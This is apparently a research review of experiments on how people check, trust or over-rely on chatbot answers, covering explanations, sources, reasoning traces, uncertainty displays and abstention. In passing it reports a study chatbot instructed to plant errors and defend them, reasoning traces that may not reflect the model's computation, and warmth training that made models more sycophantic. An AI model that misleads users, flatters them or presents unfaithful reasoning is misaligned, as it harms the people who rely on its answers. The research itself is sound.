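*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 participants each answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. When asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 did not mention checking. The browser records show that 82 people opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 did so on none. The other 54 did so on some questions, fewer than half the number who had described checking selectively.

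The participants had a search button beside the chatbot, which probably led them to check more than usual. But they were no more likely to open an outside website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. How much they checked depended mainly on the person, and those with more trust in chatbots opened fewer outside pages.

### What people do when researchers watch them

Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed 30 adults in 2023 as they researched questions such as whether a friend should buy an expensive detox kit. Each participant used both Google and Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot that cited sources. Everyone consulted at least three sources on Google, while half opened the chatbot's links, mainly to check whether it had summarised the pages correctly. Opening the links can catch a bad summary, but it is a weaker test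 than looking for other sources that agree, because the chatbot chose the pages.

All 30 participants asked the chatbot at least two questions about the topic. None asked how expert its sources were or whether scientists agreed, although the researchers had shown them beforehand how to ask such questions. Twelve said they trusted the chatbot because a machine is more objective or knows more than a person. One said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?"

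These participants seem much less inclined to challenge a chatbot than the people in the logs. Most had little experience with chatbots, and no error message would show them that an answer about detox diets was wrong. The study is also small and old, so it is better evidence of how people check answers than of how often they do.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in mouse movements and keystrokes. They gave 77 people three kinds of task: ranking equipment for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if anyone asked. A participant's over-reliance score rose with the number of these errors that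 influenced their finished work.

Liu and colleagues then grouped short stretches of activity that looked alike and found five patterns related to the scores:

- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task first.** In the article and trip tasks, some people with low scores spent time near the start just reading the task page. This pattern never appeared among those with high scores.
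- **Returning to the answer.** When ranking equipment, people with high scores went back to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low scores read it and then completed the ranking on their own.
- **Rough editing.** In the article task, people with high scores scrolled quickly to an obvious place and moved large blocks of text. Those with low scores changed particular words and sentences.
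- **Hesitating, then accepting.** Nine people with high scores paused for a long time while ranking equipment, typed and deleted text in the chat, and asked follow-up questions. They still ended up using the chatbot's answers.

The people who hesitated had taken some care. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good objection to taking matches, an item the chatbot might call crucial. Another said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Judged by their chat logs, such people would count as sceptical users.

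None of these habits proves over-reliance by itself. Copying a correct paragraph is efficient, and participants had only fifteen minutes for each task. The chatbot was also instructed to defend its errors, which made challenging it less useful than it might be with an ordinary model.

### Three rules for deciding what to check

Checking every answer takes time, so it makes sense to be selective. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong asked fifteen people to judge a chatbot's answers about Alzheimer's disease. Participants took 82 seconds per answer when they had search results to consult, compared with 39 seconds when they didn't. People's accounts suggest that they check when the stakes are high, when an answer seems odd, or when it contradicts something they believe.

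A quarter of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said that whether they verified an answer depended on what could happen if it were wrong. One checked facts for university essays but not where a mistake would be harmless. Others waited for an answer to "seem wrong or unclear", or followed a "gut instinct". *The Decision to Verify* also found that a common reason for checking an answer was that it sounded wrong. One survey participant was more likely to verify an answer if an error would do more harm, if they knew too little to judge it, or if it seemed illogical.

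Checking the answers that look odd works only if wrong answers look odd more often than right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user checks those that look odd. If half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones look odd, the user checks 18 answers and finds 10 of the 20 errors. Now suppose the errors are more plausible, and only 3 of the 20 look odd. The user checks 11 answers and accepts the other 89, of which 17 are wrong. That 19% error rate is barely lower than the 20% for a user who checks nothing.

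The home office answer was plausible in this way because it applied a real rule to the wrong person. In Huang and Hong's study, many people still believed two planted errors, about tremors and rare recoveries, even with search results beside them.

The third rule depends on what the user already believes. People seldom state this rule, but 16 of the 30 participants observed by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues favoured information that fitted their views. One, who opposed giving children Ritalin, dismissed a medical recommendation on an official health website and then asked the chatbot about the drug's side effects. Scrutinising only unwelcome answers can lead people to reject correct ones, and it means they miss any error that fits their views.

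Disagreement can still be a useful warning if the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. With the earlier figures of 60% accuracy for the user and 80% for the model, they would disagree on 44 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Checking those 44 would find 12 of the model's 20 errors, while checking 44 questions at random would find about 9. But people and models may share misconceptions, which would make disagreement less useful. If the user is still right on 60 questions overall, but on only 8 of the 20 that the model gets wrong, they would disagree on 36. Checking those would find 8 errors, compared with about 7 from 36 random checks.

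In *The Decision to Verify*, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely, across six questions, to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, and the chatbot wrongly answered that it was a mosquito. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal, so the answer would fit what they knew. But mosquitoes kill by spreading disease and do not eat people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, in India.

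The employee had no prior belief about home offices that the answer could contradict, though they may have hoped for a deduction. Neither the second nor the third rule would have led them to check.

Users who check answers when the stakes are high can catch plausible errors, because they don't have to notice anything wrong with the answer first. They do have to recognise that a mistake would matter, which may be difficult with an unfamiliar tax rule. They also have to look somewhere other than the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send follow-up messages to the chatbot that had answered, and less likely to consult anything else.

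## Which features of an answer make people believe it, and do they track accuracy?

In the chat logs, the wording of an answer hardly predicted whether users would accept or challenge it. But the logs contain different answers to different questions. In an experiment, researchers can change one feature of an answer, keep the question and the rest of the answer the same, and see whether more people believe it.

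A feature can make an answer more believable whether or not the answer is right. If the chatbot had followed its "yes" to the employee with three paragraphs on how to measure a home office, the answer would have looked better supported, but it would still have described the rule for freelancers rather than employees. Not all experiments include both right and wrong answers, and those that don't can't show whether a feature helps people tell them apart.

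### Longer answers and explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers even when nobody asks them to. The explanation for a wrong answer often contains a false claim or a reasoning error, which could reveal that the answer is wrong if the reader notices it.

Steyvers and colleagues found that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In their second experiment, 179 people saw answers with long explanations, short ones or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. Their AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data moderately favoured no real difference. The researchers varied length independently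 of whether the answer was right, so length was not a guide to accuracy in this experiment.

Explanations may be more convincing than they should be for two possible reasons. The people whose ratings shape a model's training tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies. After giving an answer, a model may also produce whatever words best fit that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the model assigned the answer a low probability.

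Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared the replies in mid-2024 using ChatGPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. The last column of the table combines right and wrong replies in equal numbers, so a person who always copied Theta would have scored 50%.

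| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer tended to sound more plausible. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by almost 5.

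Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Replies with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when the answer was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

### Links to sources

Sources were more useful than explanations in this experiment. When answers had no explanation, adding three links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

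Part of the benefit probably came from reading the pages. When the answer was wrong, participants who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none and 19.5% when the answer had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

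People who didn't open the links also treated them as a sign of quality. Some participants said that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. In this experiment, a lack of links was a poor reason to reject an answer, because right and wrong answers lacked them equally often. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but users can't assume this of other sources that chatbots give, and chatbots often give no links at all.

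Explanations can draw attention away from the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could inspect the evidence behind them. They inspected it less often when the verdict came with a written explanation, although they turned to it if the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A smooth explanation of a wrong verdict would not prompt them to check. Participants also tried to judge the sources' reliability, even though the study hid where the evidence came from.

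### Contradictions within an answer

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Kim and colleagues found contradictions like this in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones.

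Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So they responded to contradictions, but only weakly, given that every contradiction in this set meant the answer was wrong. Only three explanations were contradictory, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. No right answer contained a harmless slip, so it also isn't clear how many right answers people would reject because of one.

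Consistency is a much weaker sign of accuracy than contradiction is of error. Of the 21 explanations that did not contradict themselves, 9 supported a wrong answer. The home office answer was also consistent, since the "yes" followed from the rule and only the user's job did not fit the rule. Newer models may well contradict themselves less often. If so, this warning sign would appear in a smaller share of their errors.

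### Visible reasoning and two-sided explanations

Many recent models write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of it. Palod and colleagues point to evidence that a trace may not reflect the model's actual computations, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and that a correct answer can follow a trace that makes no sense. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes between a plausible explanation, which people find coherent, and a faithful one, which matches how the model made its decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and readers can see only whether it is plausible.

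Palod and colleagues also tested how visible reasoning affects trust in their experiment with high school graduates and engineering entrance problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of them were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full trace, and the third a summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

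| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

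People judged answers with the same accuracy, 60.4%, whether they saw the full trace or the two-sided explanation, but they made different errors. Those who saw the trace accepted 75% of right answers and rejected 46% of wrong ones. Those who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 68% of right answers and rejected 53% of wrong ones. Compared with people who saw only the answer, the trace group accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while the two-sided group accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

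Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, while the full trace did not raise it. Accepted answers were most often wrong among people who saw only the answer.

The case for preferring the two-sided explanation is also weaker than it looks. The researchers ranked it first on a score called F0.5, which combines precision *P* (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of right answers that people accept) and gives more weight to precision:

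F0.5 = 1.25*PR* ÷ (0.25*P* + *R*)

The reported scores are 0.606 for the two-sided explanation and 0.589 for the full trace. But the trace's reported precision of 57.9% and recall of 76.0% give a score of about 0.608, so the two are about equal.

All these differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the 7-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with the two-sided explanation is about one standard error. The clearest effects are the rises in acceptance of right answers with the full trace and the one-sided explanation, at roughly two standard errors each. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they treat one person's eight judgements as independent. The researchers report no significance tests.

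Participants also said how well they knew each problem. The problems they said they could not solve are the closest match to unverifiable claims. On these, their judgements were correct 46.7% of the time with only the answer, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the full trace. The two-sided explanation did best on problems they thought they might solve with more time, at 64.0%. People may need some knowledge of a subject to weigh two opposing arguments, though these groups are smaller still.

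The model evaluated one integral correctly, and the reasons given against its answer were mostly mistakes it could have made but hadn't, such as getting a sign wrong. Objections like these can be raised against any answer. A useful objection would contain something specific, such as, about a tax question, that employees can't claim the home office deduction.

Participants were not good at judging which material had helped them. They called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases, more than any other kind. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the full trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A confusing trace could be a sign of a wrong answer, but participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have marked down traces for answers they had already rejected.

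The two-sided explanation would also lead people to reject many right answers if most answers were right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With the two-sided explanation, they would reject 11 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 26 of the 80 right ones. With the full trace, they would reject 9 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Readers who knew that the model was usually right would probably accept more of everything, so these figures are only a rough guide.

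*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an older fact-checking experiment, also tested explanations that argued both for and against a claim. People who saw these or one-sided explanations were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence, whether they judged correctly or wrongly. Average confidence in wrong judgements was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Stated uncertainty

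In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people were more confident in answers that began with more certain phrases. But the researchers assigned these phrases without regard to accuracy, so a hedge lowered confidence in right answers too.

The researchers then simulated a chatbot that matched its phrase to the probability the model assigned to its answer, by keeping only the ratings in which the two already matched. In these ratings, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

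However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other options is right. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A well-placed hedge is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, which these participants were not supposed to do.

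The wording of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Their own experiment tested how detailed an uncertainty display should be. They showed 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could check them using links and a search panel. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

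| Uncertainty display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Separate arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. When people saw a score for the whole answer, they accepted fewer right answers and slightly more wrong ones, although these differences could easily be due to chance.

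The displays may have failed because the scores were poor. Models often give wrong answers high confidence scores, and the researchers deliberately used typical scores instead of selecting accurate ones. The word shading instead shows how likely the model was to choose each word. A word can have a low probability simply because several others would have done just as well. Most of an answer may also be unshaded, which could make it look well supported.

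People who saw the diagram of separate arguments searched the Web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without uncertainty information, and they opened fewer links. One said there was no need to check because the AI had summarised all the key information. The diagram group did search more selectively, on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. But their final answers were no more accurate, so the better targeting at most made up for the reduced searching.

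A system could explain where its uncertainty comes from instead of giving a score. Sun's thesis includes work on explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. This could be more useful than a number because it tells the user what to look up. The employee would have seen the problem at once if the model had said "This depends on whether you are self-employed" rather than "I am 70% sure." But the model would have to identify the right source of doubt, and a plausible but mistaken explanation could send the user to check the wrong thing.

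### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it gives, 72 are right. Someone who accepts every answer then accepts a wrong one 10% of the time instead of 20%, without having to spot any errors, but gets no answer to 8 questions the model would have got right.

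When an AI declines some questions, people may also treat its other answers differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. The AI always advised one group, but for the other it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, after telling participants that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

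The effect of the AI sometimes declining to advise depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the 30% or so who rated their expertise highest, acceptance was 38.2% if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% if it had always advised and 68.1% if it had sometimes declined, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's actual accuracy on the decisions did not predict how they responded.

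The self-rated experts who always received advice seem to have grown tired of it. On questions they had initially got wrong, their acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. Acceptance did not fall in the other group. Self-rated experts also found the tasks less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes declined.

All of the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experts' greater willingness to accept it reduced under-reliance. With a less reliable AI, the same willingness might increase over-reliance. The AI also declined at random, so users couldn't use its refusals to judge which questions were hard. People who think they know little about a subject are the most likely to face answers they can't check, and their results give some reason to worry that they may trust a model slightly less if it sometimes declines, even when its advice is right.

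### A conversational tone

Tone affects whether people believe an answer, though it has no obvious connection with accuracy. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant, which replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The researchers explain that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

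*The Decision to Verify* similarly found that warmth increased agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. If current models have the same problem, a friendlier reply would be slightly more likely to be wrong, even though people would be more inclined to believe it.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, and clicking it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half did when it was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. Because the chatbot never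 gave a right answer, the experiment also could not show whether offering a check would make people doubt correct health advice.

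## How accurate are people who defer to the model?

Someone who accepts everything a model tells them will be right as often as the model is. This makes them more accurate only if they would have been right less often without it, so an experiment has to measure both the model's accuracy and the accuracy of people working without it.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is ten cents, but the right answer is five.

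Participants with an assistant had a GPT-4o chat window beside each question, which they could use freely or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, people with no assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with an assistant got 71.0% right when it answered correctly and 31.5% right when it answered incorrectly. Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15.

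These figures include the questions, almost half of the total, on which people never opened the chat window. When they opened it, they accepted 92.7% of the assistant's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. But many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have thought of it themselves. If the assistant made no difference when people left the window closed, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they opened it. On that estimate, only about a third of the people who accepted a wrong answer would otherwise have got the question right.

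### How often does the assistant have to be right?

Suppose the assistant is right on a share *p* of questions. Access to it then changes a person's average accuracy by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points.

People with the assistant do as well on average as people without it when *p*, the share of answers the assistant gets right, is 15 ÷ (25 + 15), or 37.5%. The unrounded figures give about 36%. Above that level, people with the assistant do better. The calculation assumes that people would treat each answer the same way however often the assistant was right.

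An assistant can raise people's average accuracy while lowering it on the questions the assistant gets wrong. If an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, then at the rates in the first experiment, people would get about 46 right alone and 63 with the assistant. Their score would rise from 37 to 57 on the 80 questions the assistant got right and fall from 9 to 6 on the other 20.

The break-even point also depends on how accurate people are without help. Someone who copied every answer would break even when the assistant was as accurate as they were alone, which was 45.8% for the average participant. The participants could break even with a less accurate assistant because they still got some questions right when it was wrong.

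### Payment, feedback and time pressure

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them right after each question whether their answer was correct. This group rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

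| | Correct without assistant | Correct when assistant was right | Correct when assistant was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point is higher in the last row mainly because people who were paid and got feedback did much better on their own. In the third experiment, each person answered only one question without the assistant, so those break-even points are rough.

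The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. With an unverifiable claim, a user may have plenty at stake but seldom gets feedback. Participants could also check the assistant's answers by doing the arithmetic. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. The employee with the home office question can't check the answer this way, even if they care more about getting it right.

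In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who had opened the assistant at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. They had little time to work out an answer themselves, so a right answer from the assistant helped them a great deal. But people under the time limit showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. They accepted 67.4% of the right answers they looked up and 72.3% of the wrong ones.

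### What happens to "I don't know"?

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right, but not whether they would have preferred to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Written sources seldom mention such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

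In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The researchers repeated this with wrong answers they had recorded earlier, and the share fell from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the share fell from 35% to 1%.

Accuracy also fell among unpaid participants in the last three experiments, from 27.5% of responses without AI to 9.2% with it, so people must have given up some right answers for the AI's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI were 29.6% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with AI were 75.9% confident on average and got 10% right.

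Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows the results of the experiment in which participants saw a reminder of the rule before every question.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 40% | 32% |
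| AI, no payment | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less, declined to answer a little more often and got more questions right. But they would still have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question.

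Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI changes people's willingness to rely on their own judgement but not their ability to judge, because a small payment partly restored that willingness. The experiments can't show what people would do with more at stake.

### Why these results do not give everyday error rates

The film experiments show what people do when an AI is nearly always wrong, but AI is wrong less often in ordinary use. Even on the same six questions, leading models did much better than Step 3.5 Flash when Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. All three failed to identify the car in an Italian comedy (a blue Toyota Aygo), but they were often right about the other films.

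How many errors people accept depends heavily on how many the researchers plant. Suppose users accept 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If half of the answers are wrong, 46% of the answers they accept will be wrong. If a tenth are wrong, the figure is 9%, even though the users behave the same way.

People might also accept more answers from a more reliable assistant, including more of the wrong ones, because they have seldom caught it making a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

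How much a wrong model lowers accuracy also depends on the questions. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a wrong assistant could lower accuracy by 14 points only because people could answer nearly half of the questions themselves. If a model's errors fall mostly on obscure facts that its users don't know either, accepting them is only slightly worse than guessing. It may still be much worse than leaving the question open or looking up the answer.

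### How accurate are current models?

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions on the factual test AA-Omniscience v1.1 right and about 12% wrong, so when it gives an answer, it is right about 87% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, got 67% right, and its net score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong. When Artificial Analysis revised the test, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions do not explain the improvement.

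According to Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Gemini 4 Carbon is the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. It rarely guesses when it fails to find the right answer. But a model can rarely guess and still give few correct answers. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of such guesses, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer most questions.

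These tests use difficult questions. Many everyday questions are easier, but models sometimes get those wrong too. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. The best score is 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The chance of a wrong answer on any one attempt is smaller than the remaining 7.6%, because a single wrong answer fails the question. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots' answers can change from one day to the next, which someone who asks only once can't see.

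Leading models' accuracy is well above the break-even points in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so most users should get better answers on average by deferring to one than by relying on their own knowledge. This is much less clear for specialists. A tax adviser who gets 95% of home office questions right would do worse by copying a model that gets 87% right. The employee's own accuracy is probably far lower, but the model's may also be far lower on a question that leaves out a decisive fact.

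### People who reject good advice

If people used a model that was right 87% of the time the way they used Shaw and Nave's assistant, they would get about 66% of the questions right. This is much better than 46% without help, but they would get 87% if they copied every answer. Most of the shortfall would come from questions on which they didn't open the assistant.

On these figures, copying everything becomes the better policy once the assistant is right more than about 52% of the time. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right half the time, so the participants' mixture of consulting, ignoring and overruling it did about as well as copying would have done. The same behaviour would be far too cautious with a better assistant. Participants in the first experiment had no feedback to tell them how good it was. (Whether people learn which assistants to trust is a separate question.)

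In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the assistant once or never. When people with no time limit consulted the assistant and it was right, they still rejected its answer about a fifth of the time.

People who overrate their ability seem especially likely to reject good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which 249 people worked with an AI. Those who overestimated their competence tended to discount recommendations they should have accepted. The self-rated finance experts who resisted an AI's sound advice fit this pattern.

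Under-reliance is also common with human advisers. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would be more accurate. Their own participants relied too much on the AI, possibly because few people have firm views about the colour of a cartoon turtle, whereas an investor or a quiz player may already have an answer they want to defend.

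Using AI does not necessarily give people a better idea of their own ability. Koch also describes the first of two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people solved logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions. AI assistance raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A user who takes credit for the model's work may trust their own judgement too much when they disagree with the model.

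### Is "cognitive surrender" a failing?

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task, for example to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Shaw and Nave write that "cognitive surrender" to AI is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their research, likewise says that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. People usually have to choose between the AI's judgment and their own, and both are fallible, so showing that the AI makes mistakes does not settle which to follow. Still, the term sounds like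 an accusation and many readers have taken it as one, including Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term*, which presents it as a term for how AI "melts brains".

Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions the AI would get wrong to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on a reliable tool. But participants did not know the tool was unreliable, so the results don't show that they were unreasonable to trust it. Following its wrong answers was a mistake, but not necessarily a careless one. A better criticism is that participants could have asked whether a language model was likely to know what car a character drives, though few people know enough about how models learn to ask that.

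It is also hard to tell from people's answers how much they thought. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading, and overruled it but answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Someone who worked carefully through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. The figures also cover only cases where the assistant was wrong, so they leave out cases where someone copied a right answer without reading it.

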